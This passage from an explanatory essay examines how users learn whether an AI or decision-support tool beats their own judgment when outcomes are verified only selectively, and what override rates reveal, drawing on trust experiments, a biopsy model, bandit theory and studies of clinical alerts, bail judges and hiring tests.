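In most of these experiments, participants used the machine in a single session and learned each result within seconds. Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, studied 53 people over five sessions with two days between them. The abstract gives the duration as several weeks, but one person would finish this schedule in less than two weeks. In each session, participants looked for soldiers in 30 images. They judged each image on their own, saw an AI's recommendation for five seconds and then made a final decision. They rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7 four times per session.

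Feedback came the next day. All three groups learned how their scores ranked among the participants. One group also learned their own scores and the AI's score, and another also saw six of the previous day's cases with the right answers and the AI's explanations. The third group got only the ranking. Users at work may often get results this way, late and in a batch. The Beta–Bernoulli model handles a batch easily, since 24 right answers out of 30 add 24 successes and 6 failures. The error-correction rule needs the order of the results, which a total score doesn't give.

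Fer and colleagues trained several machine-learning models to predict the trust ratings. The best was a decision tree, which splits cases by a series of simple questions. It accounted for about 70% of the variation in the ratings. Removing a participant's initial trust from the inputs lowered that figure the most, by 18 percentage points, and removing the participant's identity lowered it by 9. Removing the running totals that compared the AI's mistakes with the participant's slightly improved the predictions.

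This could mean that people mostly keep the level of trust they start with. But these totals were hard to use because only one group in three received each kind of information about the AI's mistakes, and the model recorded a zero for everyone else. Knowing a participant's identity also helps the model only if it has already seen other ratings by that person. The 70% therefore measures how well it predicts missing ratings for people whose other ratings it has seen, and it would probably do worse with new people. The researchers also left out the first session, when trust varied most and people were presumably still learning what the AI could do.

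The data support models in which trust responds to surprises, failures often carry extra weight, and people differ widely in their initial trust and in how much it changes. It is less clear whether a long good record keeps trust steady after a failure. The steadying ratings in Guo and Yang's experiment suggest that it does, but an hour with a drone simulator is weak evidence about people who have used the same machine for years. A better test would be to ask experienced users how accurate they expect the machine to be just before and just after a rare failure. A drop of 16 points would fit the error-correction rule, and almost no change would fit Beta–Bernoulli updating.

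Software updates would provide another test, because a user who no longer responds to single failures may also be slow to notice that the machine has gotten worse. Li and colleagues caution that their model may not apply where people don't learn results immediately, or where the task needs expert knowledge. A doctor reading scans usually faces both conditions, and she learns the results for only some of her patients.

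## Why a user may never learn whether the machine is better

When a doctor learns results only for the patients she sends for a biopsy, her trust in the machine affects which of its recommendations she can check. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (*Management Science*, online May 2023, in print January 2026), De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she may remain unsure whether the machine is better than she is, however many patients she sees. If the machine is worse than she is, she may even become certain that it is better.

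The underlying problem is older than AI. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein wrote about bias in evaluations of diagnostic tests, and in 1983, Begg and Greenes studied the case where doctors verify the disease only in selected patients. In their setting, an outsider analyses data that doctors have already collected, whereas the doctor in De Véricourt and Gurkan's model creates the data herself, and what she learns changes which data she creates next.

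### The model

Each patient has the condition with probability *p*, the base rate. The doctor and the machine each choose "biopsy" or "no biopsy", and their errors are independent. The machine is one of two types, better than the doctor or worse. The doctor knows the base rate, her own sensitivity and specificity, and those of both machine types, but not which type she has. Her belief *b* is the probability she assigns to having the better type.

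For each patient, she combines her own judgment, the machine's recommendation and her belief *b* about the machine into a probability of cancer. If that probability reaches a fixed threshold, she orders a biopsy. The result shows whether the machine was right, and she revises *b* by Bayes' rule. If she sends the patient home, *b* does not change. Because the stakes are high, she does what seems best for each patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

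Suppose her sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, and that both would be 90% for a better machine and 70% for a worse one. Let the action threshold equal the base rate, so that she orders a biopsy whenever the evidence makes cancer more likely than it was before anyone read the scan. Then, when she and the machine disagree, she follows the machine if *b* is above 50% and her own judgment if it is below 50%.

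With other numbers, there can be a middle band of beliefs where she orders a biopsy only if both of them favour it, or one where she orders it if either does. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that her belief always leaves this band eventually, so the band doesn't affect the long-run results.

### Belief as a running total

Each case verified by biopsy adds a fixed amount to the doctor's log-odds that the machine is the better one, and a case without a biopsy adds nothing. In this example, a better machine flags a patient with cancer with probability 0.9 and a healthy patient with probability 0.1, while a worse machine does so with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A correct flag or a correct all-clear therefore adds ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25, and a false alarm or a missed cancer adds ln(0.1/0.3), or −1.10.

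The total is a random walk, a sum of random steps. Its long-run behavior depends on the drift, the average step per patient. If the drift is constant and positive, the total grows without limit and *b* approaches 100%, while a constant negative drift sends *b* toward zero.

These are the average results for 1,000 patients at a base rate of 20%, when the machine is in fact the better type:

| Machine's recommendation | Patients | Step for each | Verified if she follows the machine | Verified if she follows her own judgment |
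|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 180 | +0.25 | 180 | 144 |
| False alarm | 80 | −1.10 | 80 | 16 |
| Missed cancer | 20 | −1.10 | 0 | 16 |
| Correct all-clear | 720 | +0.25 | 0 | 144 |
| **Total of steps** | **+116** | | **−43** | **+37** |

If she follows the machine, her log-odds that it is better fall by about 0.043 per patient, even though it is better. She sees all 80 of its false alarms but none of its 720 correct all-clears, which are most of its correct calls. If she follows her own judgment, her log-odds rise by about 0.037 per patient, because she orders biopsies for some patients the machine would have cleared, and the results usually show that the machine was right.

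### Two benchmarks

De Véricourt and Gurkan first consider two doctors who never change their rule. One always follows her own judgment but notes what the machine recommended. She learns whether the machine is better, whatever the base rate of cancer, because its recommendations don't affect whom she biopsies. Her biopsies therefore give her fair samples of the machine's recommendations for patients with cancer and for patients without it.

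The other doctor always follows the machine, so she verifies only its flags. Let *s* be the sensitivity of the machine she actually has and *f* its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. With subscripts B and W for the better and worse types, her drift is

drift = *p* *s* ln(*s*_B/*s*_W) + (1−*p*) *f* ln(*f*_B/*f*_W)

The first term is positive and the second is negative, so the sign of the drift depends on the base rate. The drift is zero at a base rate of about 33% for the better machine and about 65% for the worse one.

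One false alarm lowers her belief that the machine is better as much as about 4.4 correct flags raise it (1.10/0.25), so her belief rises only if more than about 81% of the biopsies find cancer. At a base rate of 20%, the better machine produces 180 correct flags and 80 false alarms. Only 69% of the biopsies find cancer, and she ends up certain that the machine is worse. At a base rate of 70%, the worse machine produces 490 correct flags and 90 false alarms. Here 84% of the biopsies find cancer, and she ends up certain that the machine is better, because she never sees the 210 of 700 cancers it misses.

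### What happens when belief decides whom she follows

The doctor in the full model switches between these two rules as her belief changes. The table gives the long-run result for each kind of doctor:

| Base rate | True type | Always her own judgment | Always the machine | Whichever she thinks is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | better | learns the truth | certain it is worse | swings forever |
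| Below 33% | worse | learns the truth | learns the truth | learns the truth |
| 33% to 65% | either | learns the truth | learns the truth | learns the truth |
| Above 65% | better | learns the truth | learns the truth | learns the truth |
| Above 65% | worse | learns the truth | certain it is better | may end up certain of either |

The belief also swings forever if the base rate equals the first critical value. If the base rate equals the second, the doctor still rejects the worse machine.

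When the machine is better than the doctor and the base rate is 20%, her trust in it keeps rising and falling. Once her belief that the machine is better passes 50%, she follows it, sees mostly its flags and loses confidence in it. Once her belief drops below 50%, she goes back to her own judgment, sees that the machine is often right when she is wrong, and regains confidence in it. These rises and falls balance when she follows the machine for about 47% of her patients and her own judgment for about 53%. She then judges about 85% of patients correctly, compared with 90% if she always followed the machine, and overrides it for about 14% of patients, year after year.

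When the machine is worse than its user and the base rate is 70%, the user's belief about which is better reinforces itself. If she puts the probability that the machine is better below 50%, she follows her own judgment and her estimate keeps falling on average, while above 50% she follows the machine and her estimate keeps rising on average. A few early results can decide which happens. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that each outcome can occur, but their theorem doesn't give the probabilities, which depend on her initial belief.

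A doctor who keeps switching between trusting the machine and trusting herself still uses the better machine about half the time. But a doctor who is wrongly certain that the machine is better gives up her own better judgment for good, and the biopsy results keep seeming to confirm her choice.

### When mistakes count extra

Guo and Yang's participants mostly gave failures more weight than successes. De Véricourt and Gurkan add a similar bias by multiplying the step for each machine mistake by a factor *μ* of at least 1.

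When the machine is better and the base rate is 20%, a mild bias changes little in the long run, and the doctor's belief still swings. But if she gives mistakes more than about 2.06 times their proper weight, her belief drifts down even while she follows her own judgment, and she rejects the better machine for good. At a base rate of 40%, an unbiased doctor would learn the truth, but a biased doctor's belief swings forever if the factor is between 1.37 and 2.06, and she rejects the machine if it is larger.

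The same bias can protect a doctor from a worse machine. At a base rate of 70%, a factor of 1.25 or more prevents her from becoming certain that it is better, and any factor between 1.25 and 2.06 leads her to the right answer whether the machine is better or worse. She can't rely on this unless she knows roughly what her factor is, and the helpful range is different in each clinic.

The mistrust can affect her decisions instead of her learning. In this version, she takes a weighted average of two probabilities of cancer, one based on her own judgment and the other on the machine's recommendation. The long-run results stay the same if, with these weights, whom she follows still depends on her belief about the machine. In the example, when the base rate is 50%, the weight on her own judgment must be between 40% and 57%. At a base rate of 20%, no weight meets the condition, so the theorem doesn't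 apply.

### Machines that complement the user

The doctor would often do better to combine her judgment with the machine's than to follow whichever of the two is better, which we have treated as her best policy so far. How she should combine them depends on the kind of mistakes the machine makes.

Suppose a doctor doesn't know whether her machine is a high-sensitivity one, which flags 95% of patients with cancer and 40% of those without, or a high-specificity one, which flags 60% and 5%. With the high-sensitivity machine, she should order a biopsy only if her own judgement favours it and the machine flags the patient. With the high-specificity machine, either is enough. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she always learns which machine she has if it is the high-sensitivity one. If it is the high-specificity one, she may become certain that it is the other, and she is sure to make this mistake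 if the base rate of cancer is low enough, which with these numbers means about 4% or less.

A doctor who waits for two flags verifies only flagged patients, and the high-sensitivity machine flags more patients both with and without cancer. If the biopsy finds cancer, the odds that she has that machine rise by a factor of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If it finds none, they rise by a factor of 0.40/0.05, or 8. No biopsy result can lower her belief that she has the high-sensitivity machine, because the only evidence against it is an all-clear from the machine, and she never verifies one.

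This mistake would cause her to miss many cancers. With the high-specificity machine, she finds 48% of cancers if she waits for two flags before ordering a biopsy, compared with 92% if she orders one after either flag.

### Learning from patients who go home

When judging the machine, the doctor in the model ignores every patient she doesn't send for a biopsy. She has no laboratory results for these patients, but she knows what she thought and what the machine recommended. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she would always learn whether the machine is better if she used this information correctly.

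Suppose again that the machine is better, the base rate is 20%, and the doctor is following the machine. She and a better machine would both favour "no biopsy" for 58% of patients, compared with 46% for a worse machine. Each such patient multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 0.58/0.46, or 1.26. For another 16% of patients, she favours a biopsy and the machine doesn't. A worse machine would produce equally many such cases, so they don't change the odds. Counting both groups of unverified patients changes her drift from −0.043 to +0.092.

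She doesn't have to give these patients full weight. If she multiplies their steps by a factor *ε* between 0 and 1, she can learn that the machine is better as long as *ε* is above about 0.32. At a base rate of 70%, an *ε* of about 0.21 is enough to keep her from becoming falsely certain about a worse machine.

Missing results therefore cause the failure only if the doctor also treats a case without a result as a case without information. Such a doctor could predict her own error. If her belief is just above 50% and the base rate is 20%, she can calculate that her belief after the next patient will be about 47% on average. A doctor who used all the evidence could never expect her belief to move in a particular direction.

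In ESMT Berlin's press release about the study, *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, Gurkan says that people lack opportunities to learn from a machine "unless they account for its advice continually". To do that, the doctor needs to form her own judgment of every patient before seeing the recommendation, even when she intends to follow the machine.

She also has to interpret the comparison correctly. If she applies the agreement formula to the unverified patients and ignores the base rate, she will expect a better machine to agree with her in 74% of cases and a worse one in 62%, so she will count each agreement in the machine's favour and each disagreement against it. In the example, this raises her drift from −0.043 to just below zero. She would still never settle on the truth, because she counts the 16% of disagreements against the machine when they should count neither way.

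It is probably too strong to assume that people learn nothing from unverified cases, since participants in studies by Lu and Yin and by Pescetelli and Yeung responded to agreement without any feedback. But they did so even where agreement was a poor guide, which is closer to the crude rule than to the correct one.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In reality, some results arrive late. A cancer that the machine missed will often cause symptoms that bring the patient back. This would help with a worse machine at a base rate of 70%, because the 210 missed cancers would quickly destroy the doctor's confidence in it. But with the better machine at a base rate of 20%, late news of the 20 missed cancers would worsen the drift from −0.043 to −0.065. To correct her belief, the doctor would also have to count the 720 patients who stayed well, and they rarely come back to report it.

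The doctor in the model also knows how accurate each type of machine is, which few users know. With that knowledge, she could identify the machine without any biopsies by counting how many patients it flags. At a base rate of 20%, a better machine flags 26% of patients and a worse one 38%, a difference that would usually be clear after a few hundred patients. A real user has to estimate the machine's sensitivity and specificity while judging it. If she follows every recommendation, she learns from her biopsies only what share of the flagged patients have cancer.

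In the example, the doctor also has to classify every machine as one of only two types, right 70% of the time or right 90% of the time. A machine that is right 81% of the time is slightly better than she is. But its record looks more like a 70% machine's than a 90% machine's, so she would conclude that it is worse, even if she had a laboratory result for every patient.

A doctor who follows her own judgment can count on learning whether the machine is better only if her errors and the machine's are independent. Suppose that out of 100 cancers she spots 80, and the machine spots 70 of those 80 and all 20 of the others. The machine finds 90% of the cancers. But if she biopsies only the cases she suspects, she will measure its sensitivity as 87.5%, and her results will include none of the 20 cancers she missed, where it could help her most.

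The action threshold can affect whether the doctor learns that the machine is better. The theorems about better and worse machines require that she would side with a better machine, and against a worse one, whenever it disagreed with her. In the example, with a base rate of 20%, this holds only if the threshold is between about 13% and 30%. Doctors may well order a biopsy at a much lower probability of cancer. With a threshold of 5%, she would order one whenever either she or the machine favoured it, whatever she believed about the machine. For every 1,000 patients, her biopsies would then show a better machine being right 324 times and wrong 96 times. That is about 3.4 successes per mistake, fewer than the 4.4 she needs, so she would become certain that the better machine is worse. Her decisions about biopsies would not suffer, but she might advise the hospital not to renew the machine's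 contract.

Finally, the machine in the model never changes. If it can change, a long good record slows the doctor's reaction to the change, as it does under Beta–Bernoulli updating. Suppose that at a base rate of 50% she correctly comes to trust a better machine over 1,000 patients, and then a faulty update turns it into the worse type. Her log-odds would have reached about 58 and would then fall by about 0.077 per patient, so she would follow the worse machine for about 750 more patients. A doctor whose belief fluctuates around 50% would react much sooner.

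### Would a trial solve the problem?

The doctor in the model never experiments, but she could run the experiment in the first benchmark without putting any patient at more risk than before the machine arrived. She would follow her own judgment for a fixed period and record what the machine recommends. In the example, with a base rate of 20% and an initial belief of 50%, she would need about 125 patients on average to become 99% sure that a better machine is better, and about 100 to become equally sure that a worse one is worse. Real trials would have to be much longer, because the accuracies are unknown and the differences are usually smaller than between 90% and 70%. If the machine is better, patients would not benefit from its advice until the trial ends.

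Some users do test the machine. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which participants knew an algorithm's accuracy and could assess their own skill through training and summary feedback. They ignored the algorithm when the task was easier and relied on it when the task was harder. With more opportunities to learn about it, they relied on it more and also experimented with its recommendations and verified them. These results count against assuming that users never test the machine, or that they hold a single belief about it for every case. But participants risked little by testing an algorithm in a laboratory, whereas testing an all-clear in a clinic can mean cutting into a healthy person.

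These experiments don't test the model's main prediction, because Lu and Yin's participants saw no results for individual cases and Li and colleagues' participants saw all of them. A direct test would show participants results only for the cases where they act, continue for several hundred cases, and compare base rates above and below the critical value. If the machine is better, people should keep going back and forth at the low base rate and settle at the high one.

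### Incomplete learning in economics

Economists call it incomplete learning when someone has unlimited opportunities to learn but never finds out the truth. They often study it through bandit problems, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Learning about a poor machine costs money, so the gambler may give up on a good one after some bad luck.

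*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applied this idea to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. According to the summary of the result in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), a seller who chooses optimally among a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) showed that under general conditions beliefs converge, but not necessarily on the truth. In some cases the best strategy leaves the person partly ignorant, because getting the missing knowledge would sacrifice more than it would gain.

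Harrison and colleagues study a seller who, like the doctor, knows that one of two possibilities is true and never experiments. In one example, the chance of a sale at price *x* is either 1.4 − 0.9*x* or 0.8 − 0.3*x*. Both formulas give 50% at a price of 1, so the seller cannot learn from sales at that price which one is true. The seller always charges the price that currently looks most profitable, which is 1 when the seller gives the second formula a 67% probability.

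A seller whose belief starts at 50% will always get stuck at 67% if the second formula is true, and half the time if the first is true. The price will then stay at 1, although the best price is 1.33 or 0.78, depending on which formula is true. The seller can avoid this by trying a well-chosen different price whenever the belief comes close to 67%. The expected loss over 2,000 customers is then only about what four customers bring in. If the seller keeps charging 1 there, the loss is more than 25 times as large.

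Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller's belief converges under any pricing policy, because the seller updates by Bayes' rule after every customer, including those who don't buy. This guarantee doesn't cover the doctor, because she leaves out the patients she sends home when she updates, and her belief can swing forever. If she counted those patients correctly, her belief would converge too, and in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model it would converge on the truth.

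Experimenting doesn't always lead to full knowledge. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) considers a person who experiments optimally, weighing the immediate payoff of each choice against the value of what it would teach. If a bad outcome is rare enough, this person either experiments forever and learns its true probability, or stops and is left with too high an estimate. A doctor who tests a machine sensibly and then gives up on it may therefore still overestimate how often it fails.

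### The hot stove effect

People repeat what has worked and avoid what has not. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the result the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove, avoids all stoves afterwards and never learns that most are harmless. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of restaurants. A diner who has one bad meal at a good restaurant doesn't return and never corrects the mistake, while a diner who has one good meal at a bad restaurant goes back and finds out. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) extends the argument to people who still try the disappointing option, but less often.

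The hot stove effect can make people look averse to risk or to new technology when they have merely learned from a biased set of experiences. Other causes can produce similar behaviour. Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* compares the effect with people's tendency to rely on small samples.

Unlike the diner, De Véricourt and Gurkan's doctor keeps getting evidence after she stops following the machine, because it continues to make recommendations and her own biopsies continue to test them. She will therefore correct her error if she underestimates a better machine, although what she sees while she trusts it can then mislead her again. If she overestimates a worse machine and the base rate is high, she may never correct her error. This reverses the hot stove effect, in which people correct overestimates but underestimates persist.

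The hot stove effect returns if the user switches the machine off when she loses faith in it. If the machine is better and the base rate is 20%, her belief that it is better is certain to fall below 50% at some point while she follows it. If she starts at 80%, this takes a few dozen patients on average. With the machine off, she sees no further recommendations, so her belief stays where it is and she never learns that the machine was better.

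Denrell and March note that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias because people give a disappointing option more chances, but they also stay longer with options that really are poor. Slower learning would only delay this doctor's decision to switch the machine off. If she halved every step, her belief would still fall, but half as fast. Leaving the machine running in the background while she follows her own judgment would give her the evidence she needs to change her mind.

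## What persistent overriding shows about the machine

Hospital software warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly, and doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites override rates between 49% and 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. The software seems poor, since its users are trained professionals who see its recommendations every day and keep deciding against them.

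Persistent overriding sometimes does mean that the machine is at fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that reminds staff to check the home medications of patients entering hospital. The alert also went off by accident when outpatient staff opened a patient's record. They had no use for it and could only dismiss it.

But users may also override a good machine, and the possible reasons lead to different predictions about which cases they override and how those cases turn out:

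| Explanation | Which cases users override | How the overrides turn out |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is poor | Those it gets wrong, often the same ones for different users | Mostly right |
| Private information | Those where the user knows a relevant fact that the machine lacks | Mostly right, though the machine may do well on the rest |
| Dislike of algorithms | Any case of disagreement, with or without special knowledge | Often wrong, if the machine judges better |
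| Too many low-value alerts | Nearly all alerts of a common type | Mostly harmless, with a few serious mistakes |
| Liability | Those where following the machine could bring blame | Fewer of the mistakes that bring blame, more of the others |
| A belief never put to the test | Those where the user is confident and no result arrives | Right or wrong, but nobody finds out |

People can turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people underused AI predictions more because they were overconfident in their own judgment than because they lacked confidence in the AI. The workplace may also matter. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), about judges who resisted a tool for predicting reoffending, points out that experiments on algorithm aversion have neglected social and organizational causes. It also notes that judges in Kentucky ignored lenient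 recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

Liability can raise or lower the override rate. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If a released defendant commits a crime, the public may blame the judge, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges could share any blame with the algorithm.

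In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The override rate therefore changed for a reason unrelated to the algorithm's quality.

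Finally, a user may never have had the chance to find out that she is wrong, like the doctor De Véricourt and Gurkan describe, whose trust in a better machine can rise and fall forever.

### How much an override rate can prove

Suppose a hospital manager thinks a machine is equally likely to be good or poor, and is sure that doctors would often override a poor one. Suppose also that the only other possible cause of frequent overriding is dislike of algorithms, which has a 25% chance of being present. A high override rate would then be four times as likely if the machine is poor as if it is good (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.25 = 4), and observing one would raise the probability that the machine is poor from 50% to 80%.

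Now suppose that each of the five other causes has an independent 25% chance of being present, and that any one of them is enough to produce a high override rate. A good machine would then have a high rate with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.3, and the probability that the machine is poor rises only to 57%.

A longer record of overriding adds little evidence about the machine, because the years are not independent. Whatever caused a high rate one year will probably cause it again the next.

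People also disagree with the machine in some cases without having seen its recommendations. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares Wisconsin judges' bail decisions with the recommendations of a risk-assessment tool. Judges who had not received the recommendations decided differently in about 30% of cases, and in more than two thirds of those the tool's recommendation was harsher. If judges who do receive the recommendations override 30% of them, they may be deciding as they would have without the tool.

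### Counting who was right

Disagreements with known outcomes are much stronger evidence. The machine's accuracy is the share of cases that both get right plus the share that only the machine gets right. The user's accuracy is the share that both get right plus the share that only the user gets right. Subtracting one from the other gives

machine's accuracy − user's accuracy = share only the machine gets right − share only the user gets right

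The agreements cancel out when we compare the machine's accuracy with the doctor's, so nobody needs to verify them. This holds whether or not the errors are independent. For example, if the errors are independent and the machine is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, only the machine is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases and only the doctor in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The difference is 10 percentage points, the same as the difference between 90% and 80%.

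With two options, either the doctor or the machine must be right whenever they disagree. Here the machine is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%. If the doctor checked about 50 disagreements, from roughly 190 patients, they would have an 80% chance of detecting that the split isn't even.

The checked cases must be a fair sample of all disagreements, though. Take the earlier example of a better machine at a base rate of 20%, where the doctor's sensitivity and specificity are both 80% and the machine's both 90%. Among 1,000 patients, doctor and machine will on average disagree about 260:

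| Doctor's judgment | Machine's recommendation | Patients | Machine right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| biopsy | no biopsy | 160 | 144 | 16 |
| no biopsy | biopsy | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| **All disagreements** | | **260** | **180** | **80** |

If the doctor always follows her own judgment, she gets laboratory results only for the 160 patients she wanted to biopsy, and the machine was right in 90% of those cases. If the hospital instead checked only the flags she overrode, it would find that she was right in 64% of those cases, and it might wrongly conclude that she judges better than the machine.

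Some mistakes are also worse than others. Of the 100 patients whose flags she overrode, 36 had cancer. She was right about the other 64, but if missing a cancer is more than about 1.8 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy (64/36), these overrides did more harm than good.

A user who is less accurate than the machine can still improve on its decisions if she chooses her overrides well. Suppose the machine is right about 90 of 100 patients, and the doctor overrides it on only five, about whom she knows something special. If four of her overrides correct errors and one introduces an error, the final decisions will be right for 90 + 4 − 1 = 93 patients. The hospital should therefore check the overrides to learn whether overriding helps. Checking all the initial disagreements would instead show whether the doctor or the machine judges better alone.

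### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of private information in the 1950s. A formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should override the formula.

Meehl's example is so convincing because anyone can recognize a broken leg, and it nearly always keeps people at home. Most private information is weaker. If a recommendation has a 90% chance of being right, the odds in its favour are 9 to 1. A new fact should reverse it only if that fact is more than nine times as likely when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. A fact that is 100 times as likely leaves the recommendation with an 8% chance of being right. A vague bad impression that is only twice as likely leaves it with an 82% chance, so the user should still follow the machine. (This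 assumes that the impression doesn't come from something the machine has already taken into account.)

People sometimes have useful information that the AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), giving radiologists contextual information that the AI didn't have improved their performance on average, while giving them the AI's predictions did not.

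But people with useful information may still use it badly. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, hypothesizes that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights every time. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of a product, the manager predicts 140, and she always takes the midpoint, which here is 120. That is too low if her prediction is higher because she knows about a promotion that will add 40 sales, and she should have stayed at 140. If she has no special knowledge and her prediction is just a worse guess, 120 is too high and she should have accepted the algorithm's 100.

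In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average in this way, which increased their prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, showing users which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it worked, reduced the error by 25%. A user who knows that the algorithm ignores promotions can start from its forecast and add only the effect of the promotion. In a third experiment, encouraging people to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for their private information reduced the error by 34%.

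A user who averages her own forecast with the algorithm's changes the algorithm's forecast almost every time, so her high rate of changes is little evidence about either the algorithm or her own knowledge. Large changes to some forecasts and none to the rest would be better evidence that she sometimes knows something the algorithm doesn't.

### Alerts that are correct but useless

An alert can be correct and still not be worth acting on. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) examines a system that checks prescriptions at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. It uses fixed rules rather than machine learning. The hospital had already switched off 12 of the system's 19 types of check, but the other seven still produced 1,799 alerts for 160 patients.

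Of these alerts, pharmacists examined all the severe ones and all the warnings about duplicate prescriptions, 647 in total. They judged 535 (83%) correct in content, but only 105 of those relevant to the patient. For example, the system correctly warned that taking candesartan and spironolactone together can raise potassium to a dangerous level, but the warning was irrelevant if a patient's potassium was normal.

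Bauer and colleagues did not measure overrides, but their figures show how little an override rate would reveal. A doctor who dismissed exactly the 542 alerts that were wrong or irrelevant would have an override rate of 84%. Another doctor who dismissed 84% of the alerts at random would have the same rate but ignore about 88 of the 105 that mattered.

An override rate also leaves out problems that the machine never flags. The pharmacists recorded 244 interventions, such as advising a doctor to change a prescription, and 158 of these did not come from an alert. A system that raised only the most obvious alarms could have a low override rate and still miss almost every other problem.

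Frequent false alarms can cause alert fatigue, in which overriding becomes a habit and clinicians may overlook true warnings too, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains. The review of shared decision support describes a medical centre whose doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After a redesign cut alerts by 75%, doctors accepted them more readily. If acceptance rises when a hospital removes trivial alerts and leaves the others unchanged, doctors were probably not rejecting the whole system out of dislike for computers.

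Alerts from the same system can differ greatly in how often they stop a prescription. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's system intercepted prescriptions for 97% of alerts at the mandatory level, 54% of warnings and 1% of reminders. The levels cover different kinds of problem, so the gap may reflect how serious the problems were as well as how easily doctors could ignore the alerts. Either way, a single override rate for the whole system would depend mostly on how many reminders it sent.

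The override rate can vary as much between users, even for a single type of alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes may slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 4% of them in emergency care, 52% in family and internal medicine and 57% in rheumatology.

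The patient's history explains a lot of the overriding. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a record of earlier use of such painkillers, but only about 4% of those for other patients. They may have had private information that the patient had taken the drug safely, or they may have been renewing a prescription out of habit. Checking how those patients fared would help to distinguish between these explanations.

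### Recruiters, merchants and hotline workers

Employers often see how their hires turn out, which makes overriding easier to study. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) examined 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Half of all workers left within about three months, so the firms cared a lot about how long people stayed. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer, so the test contained useful information.

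The researchers counted an exception whenever one of the 445 managers hired an applicant while passing over someone with a better colour rating. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Workers stayed in the job for 6–7% less time when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. In firms that measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that these workers made up for their shorter stays by working faster. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test did not measure, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

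Hoffman and colleagues could also compare the outcomes of both choices when a manager passed over an applicant and then hired the same person in a later month. Passed-over applicants rated green stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

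The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have ignored the test. The main result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to happen. However, they did not assign managers' exception rates at random, and they caution that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs.

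In retail, the value of overriding can depend on the product. In a field experiment at a seller of replacement car parts, merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining ones, possibly because a new product has a short sales history, so a merchant's knowledge of the market adds more.

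A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a rare test of whether users can tell when a machine is wrong. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. They need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call with one of the highest scores for the risk that a child will be placed outside the home. The fault fed wrong inputs into the calculation, such as zeros where a family did have a record, so some of the displayed scores were wrong.

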